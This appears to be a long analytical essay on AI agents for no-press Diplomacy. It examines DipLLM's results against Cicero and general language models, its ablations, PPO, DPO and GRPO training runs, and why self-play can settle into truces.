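|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 13.1% | 47.1% | 38.3% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 14.7% | 47.8% | 37.5% | 100.0% |
| 10 | 20.2% | 15.6% | 47.4% | 37.0% | 100.0% |

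The opponent must be Cicero, or at least cannot be DipNet, because DipLLM without search scored 29.4% against six copies of DipNet elsewhere in the paper and would not drop to 16.7% against the same opponent.

DipLLM wins 13.1% of its games in the first row, which does not mean it is weaker than Cicero, even though 13.1% is less than one in seven. An equal share of the score is always one in seven, but an equal share of wins is smaller when some games end without an outright winner. If seven equally strong agents played and 70% of games had an outright winner, each agent would win 10%. DipLLM's win rate could therefore be above an equal share, and its score of 16.7% suggests that it was.

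The row conflicts with the earlier test, in which Xu and colleagues describe DipLLM's win rate as above 14.3% even against Cicero with search. If both reports are correct, search made Cicero easier to beat. Xu and colleagues may have plotted the score and labelled it as a win rate, since the score of 16.7% is above 14.3% and the win rate of 13.1% is not. The row's outcomes also add up to only 98.5%. If the missing 1.5 points are wins, the win rate would be 14.6% and the conflict would disappear. Only the original game records could settle this.

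Ten steps of search raised DipLLM's score by 3.5 points, more than its lead over Cicero in the main table. Even a short search finds better orders than DipLLM learned to give, so its training did not capture everything that search offers. Xu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and lacked the computing power to take it further. If Cicero had no search in these games, the table also does not show how the two would compare if both searched.

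### Against general language models

Xu and colleagues ran another pool with three language models that had no training for Diplomacy: OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1.

| Agent | Score | Won | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipLLM | 60.7% | 69.7% | 3.2% |
| o3-mini | 16.3% | 13.9% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.6% | 10.8% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.7% | 1.8% | 57.9% |

The margin is so large that no plausible error in the table would reverse it. The result shows that a small model with specialised training could beat much more capable general models that had none. But o3-mini's 16.3% does not show that it is better than DNVI, which scored 6.6% in the other pool, because DNVI played against Cicero while o3-mini could take points from GPT-4o.

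The test is less informative about current models. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3-mini in January 2025, and DeepSeek released R1 that same month. As of October 2026, both companies have replaced these models with several newer generations. DipLLM's advantage over a current model could be much smaller, or gone.

The format in which the models gave their orders may also have mattered. Without fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B scored 0.2% against DipNet when it wrote all its orders at once and 9.9% when it chose them unit by unit. Xu and colleagues do not say which format the three general models used. If they wrote all their orders at once, part of the gap comes from the format rather than from DipLLM's training.

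The table above omits the share of games in which an agent held the most centres. Xu and colleagues report 68.2% for DipLLM, which is impossible. They reserve that label for games without a winner, so the figure cannot exceed DipLLM's survival rate of 27.1%. If the label also covered wins, the figure would have to be at least 69.7%. This does not affect the main finding, but along with the appendix's other errors it is a reason to treat small differences between these agents with caution.

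### The claim about 1.5% of the data

In their abstract, Xu and colleagues write that DipLLM surpasses Cicero with only 1.5% of the data that Cicero required, and they repeat the figure in a summary for general readers at the conference where they presented the work. Neither text mentions that the amount of data for Cicero is an estimate. According to a footnote in the paper, the publications on DORA, DNVI and Cicero do not give exact amounts of training data, so Xu and colleagues estimated them from the use of graphics processors.

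Processor time is a poor measure of data because the same processor can generate many games if each turn takes a quick guess, but few if each turn takes a long search. Converting processor time into games requires an assumption about how long a turn took, which the footnote does not give. The 1.5% therefore compares a number that Xu and colleagues could count for their own model with one they had to infer for Cicero.

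The largest training set in Xu and colleagues' comparison of DipLLM with DipNet has 500 games. If that is 1.5% of Cicero's data, Cicero's data would come to about 33,000 games, roughly a quarter of the 125,261 human games that its builders started with. But in the general summary, Xu and colleagues write that earlier systems simulated millions of matches. DipLLM would then have needed at least 15,000 games, which is at least 30 times as many. The two readings cannot both be right if the unit is a game.

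The figure also excludes the data used to train the models that generated DipLLM's examples. DipNet had learned from about 150,000 human games, and the network that evaluated positions had been trained separately with reinforcement learning. Meta had also trained Llama 3 on a huge body of text before it was fine-tuned for Diplomacy. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that DipLLM relies on data other models generated through search, and they suggest self-play as a more scalable alternative.

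So the claim is better read as being about the last stage of training. A team that already has DipNet, a value network and a general language model can reach Cicero's level in no-press play with relatively few additional games. This helps teams that want to train an agent with fewer resources, because they can reuse much of the resource-intensive work. The result does not show that a team without those tools could build a strong agent on 1.5% of Cicero's data.

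### Diplodocus, people and messages

Diplodocus is a stronger benchmark than Cicero for no-press play, because Cicero was built for games with messages. Xu and colleagues call Cicero the state of the art and did not test DipLLM against Diplodocus, although it was available. Meta's code repository holds the model files for both, and researchers can request a password to download them, according to the repository's instructions as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms.

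Unlike DipLLM, Diplodocus also has a record against people. Its two versions averaged 27% and 26% in the human tournament that Bakhtin and colleagues held, which ran to 200 games and included both beginners and experts. Only two people averaged higher, one with 35% over two games and the other with 29% in a single game.

Weak opponents or a favourable power can raise a player's average, so Bakhtin and colleagues also calculated Elo ratings, which correct for both. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first and Diplodocus-Low third. Three expert players also judged the quality of the agents' orders, and each named one of the Diplodocus agents as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

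DNVI played in both pools, but its scores don't provide a common scale for comparing DipLLM with the two Diplodocus agents. DipLLM scored three and a half times as much as DNVI in its pool, while the Diplodocus agents scored about twice as much as DNVI in theirs. The opponents and settings differed, and DNVI itself scored 6.6% in DipLLM's pool and 15% in the Diplodocus pool. Only games between DipLLM and Diplodocus would show which is stronger.

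Games with people could also give different results from games between programs, as DORA's poor showing in the human tournament suggests. DipLLM has a better chance than DORA of cooperating with people, since its training target includes a human-like anchor. However, the anchor's weight in that target is unclear, and every opponent in the published tests was a program.

The tests also provide no evidence about honesty in negotiation, because the agents never negotiated. Xu and colleagues describe a game in which DipLLM, playing England, tied down French forces with armies in Burgundy and Picardy while its fleets attacked the Mid-Atlantic. England then took Spain, followed by the rest of France's territory. Xu and colleagues praise this as an effective use of deception, but it was a feint, and England had made France no promise to break. The game doesn't show whether a model trained this way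 would lie in its messages, and DipLLM was never trained to write any.

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a rerun of these tournaments. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which came out shortly after DipLLM and cites it, instead provides a way to test any language model in full-press Diplomacy without specialised training. Its comparisons involve models that have had no such training. Replicating DipLLM's main result would require the trained model, the exact Cicero network it faced and the settings for Cicero's search. Anyone who had these could also add Diplodocus to the pool with little extra work.

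## Controlled comparisons of what gives the strength

DipLLM differs from an ordinary language model in that it learned from the output of a search, orders one unit at a time, and picks each order from a short list in its prompt. The tournaments tested these features together, so Xu and colleagues removed or replaced some of them to learn which ones matter. Each resulting agent played one power against six copies of DipNet, the weakest agent in the tournaments. A high score in these games shows that a change helped, but not that the agent would do well against strong players.

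### From DipNet's games to training text

Xu and colleagues had DipNet play games to collect positions, then ran piKL-Hedge on them for 256 rounds with 50 candidate actions per player. Each round compares up to 350 alternatives across the seven players, so one position can take about 90,000 board evaluations, or fewer if the program reuses stored results. This step takes the most computation, but it runs only once.

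Each position then becomes text, with a separate record for each unit. A record gives the year and season, every power's units and centres, the empty regions and all the orders of the previous turn. It then lists the orders already chosen this turn and the candidate orders for the next unit, and ends mid-sentence. The model must finish the sentence with an order. Each record comes with the value Q^d, which weights the example in the training loss.

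DipNet receives much the same information as DipLLM, apart from the list of candidates. *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) describes its inputs as the board and the orders of the previous movement phase. If an army in Marseilles supports an army from Paris into Burgundy, the input records who owns the two armies and whom the attack threatens. The last movement phase turned out to be enough to infer who was friendly with whom. DipLLM has to work this out from sentences. Any advantage it has over DipNet therefore does not come from knowing more about the past.

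The largest training set had 500 games, or roughly 300,000 decisions if a game lasts ten years with 30 units on average. The board starts with 22 units and can hold 34, and each unit needs an order in spring and autumn, so such a game yields about 600 decisions. The total is a rough estimate, since Xu and colleagues do not give the length of the games or the number of records.

They trained Llama 3 8B for five passes through the data in batches of four records, with a learning rate of 0.0002 and a limit of 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) per record. LoRA holds its added weights in two thin matrices, whose width, called the rank, was 16. The scaling constant was 32, and LoRA conventionally multiplies the learned change by this constant divided by the rank, here 2. Dropout switched off a random 5% of the inputs to the added weights at each step, which discourages memorising. These are ordinary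 settings, and a team with one or two good graphics processors could probably run this stage.

### The effect of each part

An ablation measures how much worse a system performs without some of its parts. Xu and colleagues tested two parts, the unit-by-unit format (which they call autoregressive factorization) and the fine-tuning.

| Unit by unit | Fine-tuned | Score | Won | Survived without winning | Eliminated |
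|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.2% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 95.7% |
| No | Yes | 0.8% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 80.8% |
| Yes | No | 9.9% | 6.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| Yes | Yes | 29.4% | 25.2% | 45.9% | 29.0% |

Fine-tuning adds 0.6 points when the model writes all its orders at once and 19.5 points when it decides unit by unit. Because fine-tuning adds so little without the unit-by-unit format, the model's strength can't be split into separate shares for format and training.

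The surprising result is in the third row. Llama 3 8B with no Diplomacy training won one game in fifteen against DipNet, but it lost all its centres in nearly every game when it had to write its orders in one go. The two tests differed only in how the model was asked for its orders.

### Why writing all the orders at once fails

Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to the vast number of possible actions. This is at most a partial explanation, because a model that writes all its orders in one text also produces them one after another.

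A large action space gives the model many ways to go wrong. Without a list of legal orders, it must know which regions border each other, which of them a fleet can enter, and which supports are legal. It must also write each order in a form that the game program accepts. A unit without a valid order holds. If each order had a 10% chance of being invalid, a power with three units would have all its orders valid in 73% of turns, and a power with ten units in only 35%. An invalid order can also waste others, as when two armies support an attack that never starts.

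Error rates of this size occurred in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, where the game program rejected between 6% and 14% of the orders from general models, even though the prompt listed every legal move. Those models were mostly much larger than Llama 3 8B, and they still completed full games without fine-tuning. This suggests that a model can handle a whole turn at once if it is given the legal moves, although the opponents in those games were other language models, not DipNet.

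Fine-tuning on 500 games ought to teach a model the notation and probably much of the map. The agent's score of 0.8% after that training is so low that it could also be due to an error in the set-up. Xu and colleagues do not report how many of the agent's orders were legal, which would show whether it played badly or the program threw away its orders.

The one-step agent also differs from DipLLM in its training loss. Xu and colleagues describe its training as supervised fine-tuning on the same data, which would leave out DipLLM's weighting by value. This probably matters little. If Q is a share of the final score, the value part of the weight varies by a factor of less than three, and leaving it out cannot turn a working player into one that loses all its centres in four games out of five.

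### The six candidate orders

The unit-by-unit format also includes a list of candidate orders. In Xu and colleagues' published sample prompt, Turkey's fleet in the Ionian Sea may move to the Adriatic Sea, Greece, Naples or Tunisia, or support a Turkish attack on Greece from Bulgaria or the Aegean Sea.

The rules allow the fleet in the Ionian Sea 25 orders, not counting convoys, and the prompt leaves out at least 19 of them. The fleet can hold, move to any of the nine regions it borders, support any of three neighbouring units where they stand, or support twelve different moves by other units into those regions.

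The six orders that remain are well chosen, and the selection reflects a good deal of knowledge about Diplomacy. They include all three attacks on neighbouring supply centres and both supports for a Turkish attack on Greece. Six orders drawn at random from the 25 would include all five of these less than once in 8,000 draws, and would include the best order, the move to Greece, in only 24% of draws.

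The list also leaves out the order to hold, and this omission may help an untrained model more than anything else. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Mistral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time under the original prompt. Successive rewrites of the prompt that pressed the model to attack cut this to 24.1%. Similar rewrites raised another model of that size, Devstral-Small, from three wins in ten games to nine. When a unit's list has no hold order, the model cannot choose to hold with that unit. One published list is not enough to tell how often the hold order is left out.

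#### Where the list comes from

Xu and colleagues limit the search that produced the training data to six "candidate actions per unit". This may mean that each unit gets at most six orders, which fits the sample prompt. It may instead cap the number of whole actions in proportion to a power's size, so that a power with three units gets 18 candidates rather than 50, which would make the six orders in the sample a coincidence.

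During training, the list probably comes from the network's list of likely actions that piKL-Hedge already uses. A program could collect the different orders that these actions contain for the Ionian fleet and print them. The Turkish orders support this guess. When the model reaches the Ionian fleet, Turkey has already ordered Bulgaria and the Aegean fleet to support an attack on Greece, so neither will move there, but the list still includes orders to support their moves. It must therefore have been drawn up without regard to the orders chosen earlier in the turn.

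DipLLM does no search during play, but its prompt still needs a list of candidates. The published prompt and settings don't show where this list comes from. The most likely source is the network that proposes candidates, since it is still available with search turned off and takes little compute to run once per turn. A hand-written filter that favours supply centres could produce a similar list. The code that builds the prompts during play would show the actual source.

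If a specialist network supplies the list DipLLM chooses from, how much that network contributes to DipLLM's strength depends on which network it is. DipNet would score 14.3% in this test on its own. If DipNet supplies the list, Llama does worse than DipNet before fine-tuning, at 9.9%, and about twice as well as DipNet after it, at 29.4%. Most of DipLLM's advantage would then come from fine-tuning, which taught it to choose well among the suggestions.

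Jacob and colleagues tested eight no-press agents in a mixed pool. Their human-imitation network averaged 7.9% when it chose its own orders and 32.9% when a search chose from up to 30 of its suggestions.

If the list came from a stronger network, such as one trained by reinforcement learning, more of the credit would belong to the list. It might contain so few bad orders that even a careless choice from it could beat DipNet. Three simple tests would help: an agent that picks at random from the list, one that always takes the network's first choice, and DipLLM with every legal order in its prompt. Xu and colleagues report none of them. Giving the one-step model the same lists would also help, because their ablation changes both the format and, as far as the published prompt shows, the list.

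Whichever network it is, a team that wants the cheaper route and follows the published recipe will probably need a specialist Diplomacy network at every turn of play as well as during training.

### DipNet and DipLLM on the same data

Xu and colleagues also asked whether a language model is needed. They fine-tuned both DipNet and Llama 3 8B on the same collected games, using training sets of different sizes, and tested each fine-tuned model against six copies of the original DipNet.

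DipNet starts ahead, at 14.3% against the untrained Llama's 9.9%, because it had already been trained on Diplomacy. DipLLM overtakes it with 100 games of training data and leads by 6.7 points with 500. Both were still improving at 500 games, where the curve ends, so it is unclear whether more data would widen the gap or let DipNet catch up.

If the 500-game DipLLM is the agent that scored 29.4% in the ablation, DipNet trained on the same data reached about 22.7%, a gain of about eight points. DipLLM finished about 15 points above parity. A much smaller specialist network that learned from the same search therefore achieved more than half of DipLLM's margin over the original DipNet, and the language model added the rest.

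The remaining difference also has more than one possible source. DipNet learned with a method from Meta's earlier work on self-play, while DipLLM learned with its own loss, so they differ in training as well as architecture. Xu and colleagues give DipNet's size as 0.3 billion parameters, compared with eight billion for Llama. And if DipNet or a similar network supplies DipLLM's candidate orders, the test compares DipNet alone with a language model combined with a specialist network. The better choices would still come from the language model, but the result would not show that it learned the game from 100 games of data.

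The test also favours agents trained on DipNet's games, because playing against six DipNets leads to positions like those in the games. This helps both contestants. DipLLM's result in direct play against Cicero is some evidence that it also copes with positions that are rarer in its training data.

### Other ways to train the same model

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues compare their loss with two standard training methods, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO). They again test the resulting models against six DipNets.

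| Training | Score | Won | Survived without winning | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, unit by unit | 9.9% | 6.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| DPO | 1.2% | 0.7% | 38.2% | 61.1% |
| PPO | 23.4% | 20.2% | 45.4% | 34.4% |
| Xu and colleagues' loss | 29.3% | 25.2% | 45.8% | 29.0% |

PPO is a form of reinforcement learning. The model tries an order, and training compares the resulting reward with what the model could have expected from that position. The difference is the advantage A. If r is the order's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of

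the smaller of r × A and r′ × A

where r′ is r kept within a narrow range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. For an order that did better than expected and had a probability of 25%, the objective stops growing once the probability reaches 30%. The limit keeps a few lucky results from changing the model too much in one step.

DPO uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, with no reward in the training itself. For each pair it minimises

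log(1 + exp(−s × (Δ_preferred − Δ_rejected)))

Here Δ is the change in an answer's log probability since training began, and s is a constant. Xu and colleagues labelled the pairs by the size of an outcome-based reward. They attribute DPO's failure to noisy labels, because such preferences are ambiguous in a game with several players, especially for joint actions and long-term plans.

In the attack on Munich, France's move from Burgundy succeeds with Italian support unless Austria cuts that support. If Austria does so a third of the time, a label based on a single outcome marks a good move as the worse choice a third of the time. The search averages over many draws of the other players' orders, and with 256 independent draws the standard error in that success rate would be about three percentage points. A preference label also discards the size of the difference, so training would treat a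 pair whose scores differ by ten points the same as one whose scores differ by a tenth of a point.

Noisy labels still don't fully explain the result. Training on pure noise should leave the model's score roughly where it started, which was 9.9% if the DPO agent used the unit-by-unit format. The agent scored 1.2%, so training made it worse.

The formula allows one way for this to happen, because it depends only on the gap between the two answers. Suppose both orders start at 30%, and training cuts the preferred order to 15% and the rejected one to 1.5%. With s = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.10, although the preferred order is now half as likely. The remaining 83.5% goes to orders that the pair never compared, which may be worse than either. Whether this happened to the DPO agent is unknown, but we could find out by comparing its probabilities for the preferred orders before and after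 training.

PPO did much better, more than doubling the untrained score and coming out slightly above the 22.7% estimated for the fine-tuned DipNet. Xu and colleagues' own method beat PPO, which bears on whether a model learns more from the values that a search computes than from rewards for its own attempts. The comparison cannot support their conclusion that structured game rewards work better than noisy preference labels, because PPO learns from rewards and uses no preference labels.

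Even on that point the evidence is limited. Xu and colleagues do not describe PPO's reward, its number of training games, or its settings. PPO is sensitive to all of these, and the team had much more reason to tune its own method than a baseline. If PPO learned from final scores in live games, reaching 23.4% without any search values would be impressive. If it learned from the same logged data and search values as DipLLM, the result would be weak evidence about learning from game reward.

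Both scores have a standard error of 0.2 points, so chance in the test games is very unlikely to explain the 5.9-point gap. The standard error does not account for variation between training runs. The table appears to report one run per method, and a second PPO run with the same settings could score several points higher or lower. The comparison shows that the search-based loss beat PPO as this team ran it, but not that reinforcement learning is the weaker approach for Diplomacy. It also did not include newer methods such as GRPO.

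## Training runs by reinforcement learning without messages

Xu and colleagues trained DipLLM on the output of a search. They tested learning from reward only with a PPO baseline, which came second. Builders of Diplomacy agents have since adopted a newer method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), mostly in games with messages. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analyses training runs in full-press Diplomacy, and GoodStartLabs' *Diplomacy RL* applies GRPO to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters.

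In the winter of 2025–26, Ben Glickenhaus used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B, an openly available 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, to play Diplomacy with orders but no messages. GRPO needs neither the search nor the value network that DipLLM relied on, so his run tests how well a general model can learn to play from game reward without them.

### How GRPO scores an attempt

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for mathematics problems. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO scores each answer against the group's average. PPO instead compares each result with a value model's prediction. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so dropping it saves a lot of memory and computation.

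A program can check a mathematical answer at once, but it cannot judge a turn of Diplomacy that quickly, because a bold attack that looks good may lose a centre two years later. Glickenhaus therefore used a position as the question and the rest of the game as the answer. The model plays up to some position, and the program copies the game at that point. In each copy, the model samples its orders again and plays to the end. All the copies start from the same board, so the program can fairly compare their final rewards.

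In Glickenhaus's example, a game in which the model finishes second with seven centres earns 40.7 points. GRPO does not use that number directly. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for the advantage A of attempt *i*:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four copies of a poor position end with 40.7, 25, 20 and 14.3 points. The mean is 25 and the standard deviation 9.8, so the 40.7 has an advantage of +1.6. In a strong position, the four copies might end with 40.7, 60, 65 and 74.3 points. The mean is now 60, and the same 40.7 has an advantage of −1.6. Training makes what the model wrote more likely in the first case and less likely in the second. This is sensible, because second place with seven centres can be a good result from a poor position and a bad one from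 a strong position.

The rest of the method resembles PPO. With r and r′ defined as in PPO, but for each token instead of each order, training maximises

average of [the smaller of r × A and r′ × A] − β × KL(model ‖ reference model)

The last term penalises drift from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. The penalty in piKL-Hedge has the same form, but its reference policy imitates human Diplomacy players, whereas this one is a general model with its own tendencies in choosing moves.

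Forking the game removes the luck of the earlier turns, but luck in the later turns still affects the reward. If an order is worth five points on average and the rest of the game varies with a standard deviation of 15 points, a copy with that order gets a higher reward than a copy without it only about 59% of the time. DipLLM's search reduced this kind of noise by averaging over 256 rounds for each position. GRPO has to average it out over many groups, which takes a lot of computation because every attempt is a game played to the end. For eight copies with ten turns left, the model has to write 80 sets of orders if simple programs play the other six powers, and 560 if it plays all seven.

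### Credit for individual orders

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that GRPO assigns the same value to every token of an attempt. This is crude in a long game because, if the model does well, training reinforces its wasted orders along with the good ones.

Glickenhaus added a weight for individual orders, giving +1.5 to a support that mattered and −1.5 to a void one. If France orders Burgundy to Munich with support from the Ruhr, and one German army holds in Munich, the support matters because the attack would fail without it. If France orders the Ruhr to support that move but orders Burgundy to hold, the support is void.

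The weights make the most sense if training adds them to the attempt's advantage. A void support with a weight of −1.5 in a bad game with an advantage of −1 would then get −2.5. Multiplying the two numbers would give +1.5, and the model would learn to repeat the void support.

Either way, a weight of 1.5 is large. In a group of four, no attempt can have an advantage above 1.73, so on the same scale a single useful support counts for nearly as much as the best possible result of the game. This should teach the mechanics of support quickly, but it also encourages the model to look for attacks that need support, whether or not they are worth making.

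The penalty may also do harm in no-press games, where a void support can be a deliberate signal to another player. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues call a support for another power effective if the attack or defence would have failed without it. Only 7.7% of such supports were effective in human games without messages, compared with 23.6% in games with private messages. Some of the ineffective supports were surely mistakes or precautions, but others were offers to cooperate. If Glickenhaus's penalty covers supports for foreign units, it trains the model to stop making offers that other players might not take up.

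### Admitting only legal orders

An untrained language model also wastes units by writing orders the rules forbid. Glickenhaus dealt with this by constraining the decoding, the step that turns the model's probabilities into text. Before each token, a program with a list of the position's legal orders sets the probability of every token that cannot continue one of them to zero and rescales the rest. The model then selects from the remaining tokens. After "army Munich to", for example, only the names of regions the army can reach remain.

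The share of valid orders rose from about 50% to about 75%. If errors were independent, that would raise a three-unit power's chance of a fully valid turn from 13% to 42%.

A filter that admits only legal orders should bring the share of valid orders to 100%. A quarter are still invalid, which suggests that Glickenhaus's count of valid orders is stricter than the filter, or that the filter does not cover everything the model writes. Void supports probably explain part of the gap, because a support can be legal when the model writes it but void once the supported unit's order is known. The filter could also catch void supports for the player's own units if the model wrote its moves before its supports, but it could not do so for other players' units, because their orders are secret.

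DipNet has had a similar filter since 2019, but legal orders can still be ineffective. Paquette and colleagues tested a version that could give only legal orders and could not see the board. It supported other powers' units more often than any other agent they measured, but only 0.62% of those supports were effective.

Filtering token by token can also distort the model's choice of orders. Suppose the model starts a support order with a probability of 70% and a move order with 30%. All its moves are legal, but 99% of the supports it would go on to write are not. Discarding illegal orders and trying again would produce a support only about 2% of the time, because nearly all attempted supports would be discarded. The token-by-token filter instead lets the model start a support 70% of the time, then forces it to complete a legal one. The model therefore gives many supports to which it assigned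 very low probability, which may be one source of void supports and a reason to penalise them.

Better prompts can bring some of the same gains without training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, rewritten prompts that made Mistral-Small attack more often also raised its success rate with support orders by 18%.

### The score against DumbBot

Glickenhaus tested the model against DumbBot, a rule-based program that gives each region a value, ranks its orders by those values and coordinates its units. The model won 72 of 100 games before training and 80 of 100 after.

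This difference is not statistically significant. If both versions had a true win rate of 76%, the standard error of the difference between two samples of 100 games would be 6.0 points. Chance alone would then produce a gap at least as large as the observed eight points in about one comparison out of five. The 95% confidence interval for the true effect runs from a loss of about four points to a gain of about 20. Detecting a real improvement of eight points with 80% probability would take about 440 games with each version.

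The case is even weaker if Glickenhaus picked the trained version because it scored well. With 100 games per test, the best of five equally good versions would on average score about five points above its true level, which would account for more than half of the gain. Testing the chosen version in a new set of games would remove this bias.

#### What counts as a win

In Glickenhaus's results by power, a "win" most likely means having the most centres when the game stopped. It can't mean an outright win, which takes 18 centres, because one power won 100% of its games while holding 7.9 centres on average. A player could lead with 7.9 centres, since the other six would then average about 4.4. If the 100 games were spread evenly over the seven powers, each power's result rests on only about 14 games, and a perfect record over 14 games is compatible with a true win rate as low as 77%.

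Paquette and colleagues report that DipNet, a specialist network trained on human games, won 74.8% of 950 games outright against six DumbBots. In another 9.2%, it finished with the most centres but fewer than 18. If a win means holding the most centres, DipNet's figure is 84%, so the 80% figure is an improvement on DipNet only if it counts outright wins.

On that reading, the trained Qwen model is level with or slightly behind DipNet, and the four-point gap is within the margin of error for 100 games. The comparison is also only fair if the games are of similar length, because a player who would reach 18 centres in 1912 may not yet be ahead in 1905.

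DumbBot is also a weak opponent. When Paquette and colleagues had one copy of it play against six copies of DipNet, it won none of 950 games and lost all its centres in 95% of them. DipNet finished last in the pool that DipLLM and Cicero led. An agent that beats DumbBot four times out of five could be much weaker or much stronger than DipNet.

Qwen3-14B won 72% of its games before it had learned anything from game reward. Most of its strength against DumbBot therefore came from the general model and whatever help the prompt and the filter gave it.

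### The collapse after step 30

Performance collapsed after about 30 training steps, which is very few for reinforcement learning in a game. Paquette and colleagues made about 20,000 updates when they trained DipNet further by self-play, although each update used far less computation than a GRPO step on a 14-billion-parameter model.

The method itself could cause such a collapse in several ways, one of which is the division by the standard deviation. If four copies of a game end with 40.7, 40.6, 40.7 and 40.6 points, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the scores were 20 points apart. Once a model beats DumbBot most of the time, more and more groups will have nearly equal results. Training then responds to random differences as strongly as to meaningful ones, and the model can unlearn what it knew.

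The weights for single orders could also have dominated training. If the model learned to collect +1.5 repeatedly by arranging attacks that need support, it would improve at that and neglect the supply centres. A rising share of useful supports alongside falling game rewards would indicate this problem.

The filter could also distort training if the program sampled orders with the filter on but computed r from the unfiltered probabilities. When the rules allow only one token, its filtered probability is 1 before and after any update, but its unfiltered probability would still change, so training would push the model to prefer or avoid a token it never chose. With the filter on, a model whose writing has become incoherent also still produces legal orders, so the share of legal orders would stay high while play got worse.

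One could tell these causes apart by recording each group's spread, the number of supports and the distance from the reference model. The different remedies are skipping groups with almost no spread, shrinking the order weights, or raising β. In practice, one might stop training at the best point before the collapse, which preserves the model but leaves open whether longer training would help.

### Why self-play can settle into a truce

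DumbBot never changes, so a model trained against it alone can learn only how to beat it. Self-play gives the model opponents that improve as it does, but with seven players it can also lead to games where nobody attacks.

Suppose France and Italy can each join an attack on Munich or stay at home. A joint attack is worth 1 to each of them. A lone attack fails and costs 0.2, because the army has left a border open, and staying at home is worth 0. If the other player joins with probability p, attacking is worth

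p × 1 − (1 − p) × 0.2

This comes to +0.16 when p is 30%, so training makes attacks more common, and to −0.08 when p is 10%, so training makes them rarer. In self-play, France and Italy are the same model, so p is the rate at which the model itself attacks. Once that rate falls below one in six, each round of training lowers it further, until both players always stay at home. Neither can then gain by attacking alone, so the truce is an equilibrium.

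A general model may well start on the wrong side of this threshold, given how often untrained models hold their units.

GRPO cannot train a model out of a complete truce. If every copy of the game ends with the same centres for everyone, all the rewards in the group are equal and every advantage is zero. A small constant in the formula prevents division by zero, but the rewards still provide no learning signal. When players divide a fixed total reward, the average reward cannot be used to detect a truce either, because it is always one seventh of that total.

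The designer can change the reward so that a truce earns little. Paquette and colleagues gave their self-play agent +1 for each centre gained and −1 for each one lost, averaged with a reward for the final result. The agent didn't settle into a truce, but it cooperated less well than the DipNet that only imitated people. It supported other powers more often (9.1% of its supports, up from 7.4%), but the share of those supports that were effective fell from 10.2% to 5.3%. Its overall rating was about the same.

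### A league of opponents

League play replaces the copies with a varied pool of opponents, which can include past versions of the model, separately trained agents and rule-based programs such as DumbBot. If some opponents attack, a policy of staying at home loses centres, and if some will join an attack, p no longer depends on the model's own habit.

The best-known example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the two-player war game StarCraft II. According to *ApproxED* (2023), self-play learns fast but may cycle, with each version beating the last but losing to an older one. AlphaStar's main agents therefore played past versions in proportion to how often those versions beat them. They also played against themselves in a fixed share of games, to keep the speed of self-play.

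*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two other kinds of agent in that league. Main exploiters play only against the main agents and look for their weaknesses, while league exploiters play against the whole pool. AlphaStar's designers regularly reset both kinds of exploiter so that the exploiters would keep finding new weaknesses.

Such exploiters can find weaknesses even in superhuman agents. DORA, Meta's self-play agent, beat top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy between France and Austria, with an average score of 87% over 26 games. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, then trained another agent solely to beat DORA, and it won 90.5% of its games.

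A league takes more computation because its other members also need training. Past versions of a language model trained with LoRA take little storage, because only the added weights differ. Most of the extra computation goes to playing the additional games.

Some games don't need a league. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka and Schmid dropped the pool of opponents, along with imitation of human games and extra rewards for progress. Their agent reached first place among more than 5,000 players on the public leaderboard. But that leaderboard ranks two-player games, and the mathematical case for training against a pool of past versions also covers only two-player zero-sum games. In a seven-player game, a league is a practical remedy for truces and blind spots, though there is no proof that it leads to good play.

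### DORA and incompatible conventions

In a league of a model's past versions, all the players can still share one way of playing, and DORA shows how much that matters. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained DORA for the seven-player game without human data. On each turn of self-play, one network proposes actions for every player, a search finds an approximate equilibrium among those actions, and the agents usually play according to it. The network learns to propose the actions that are likely in the equilibrium, and a second network learns to estimate the value of positions.

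This loop can reinforce an action only if it is first proposed. In one position from the DORA paper, France is strong unless Austria plays one of two actions that drive the French army out of Tyrol, and a random draw would find one of them about once in a million tries. DORA therefore takes a promising action, changes the orders of a few neighbouring units and keeps the new version if it does better. GRPO has no such step. If a language model had the same one-in-a-million chance of choosing one of the two Austrian actions, about one in 125,000 groups of eight samples would contain one.

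Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA in one-against-six games with two other agents. SearchBot, an earlier Meta agent, searches with networks trained on human games. HumanDNVI-NPU began self-play from human-trained networks.

| One agent | Six copies of | Lone agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | HumanDNVI-NPU | 0.5% |
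| DORA | HumanDNVI-NPU | 2.2% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA, one run | DORA, another run | 7.5% |
| DORA, another run | DORA, one run | 3.2% |

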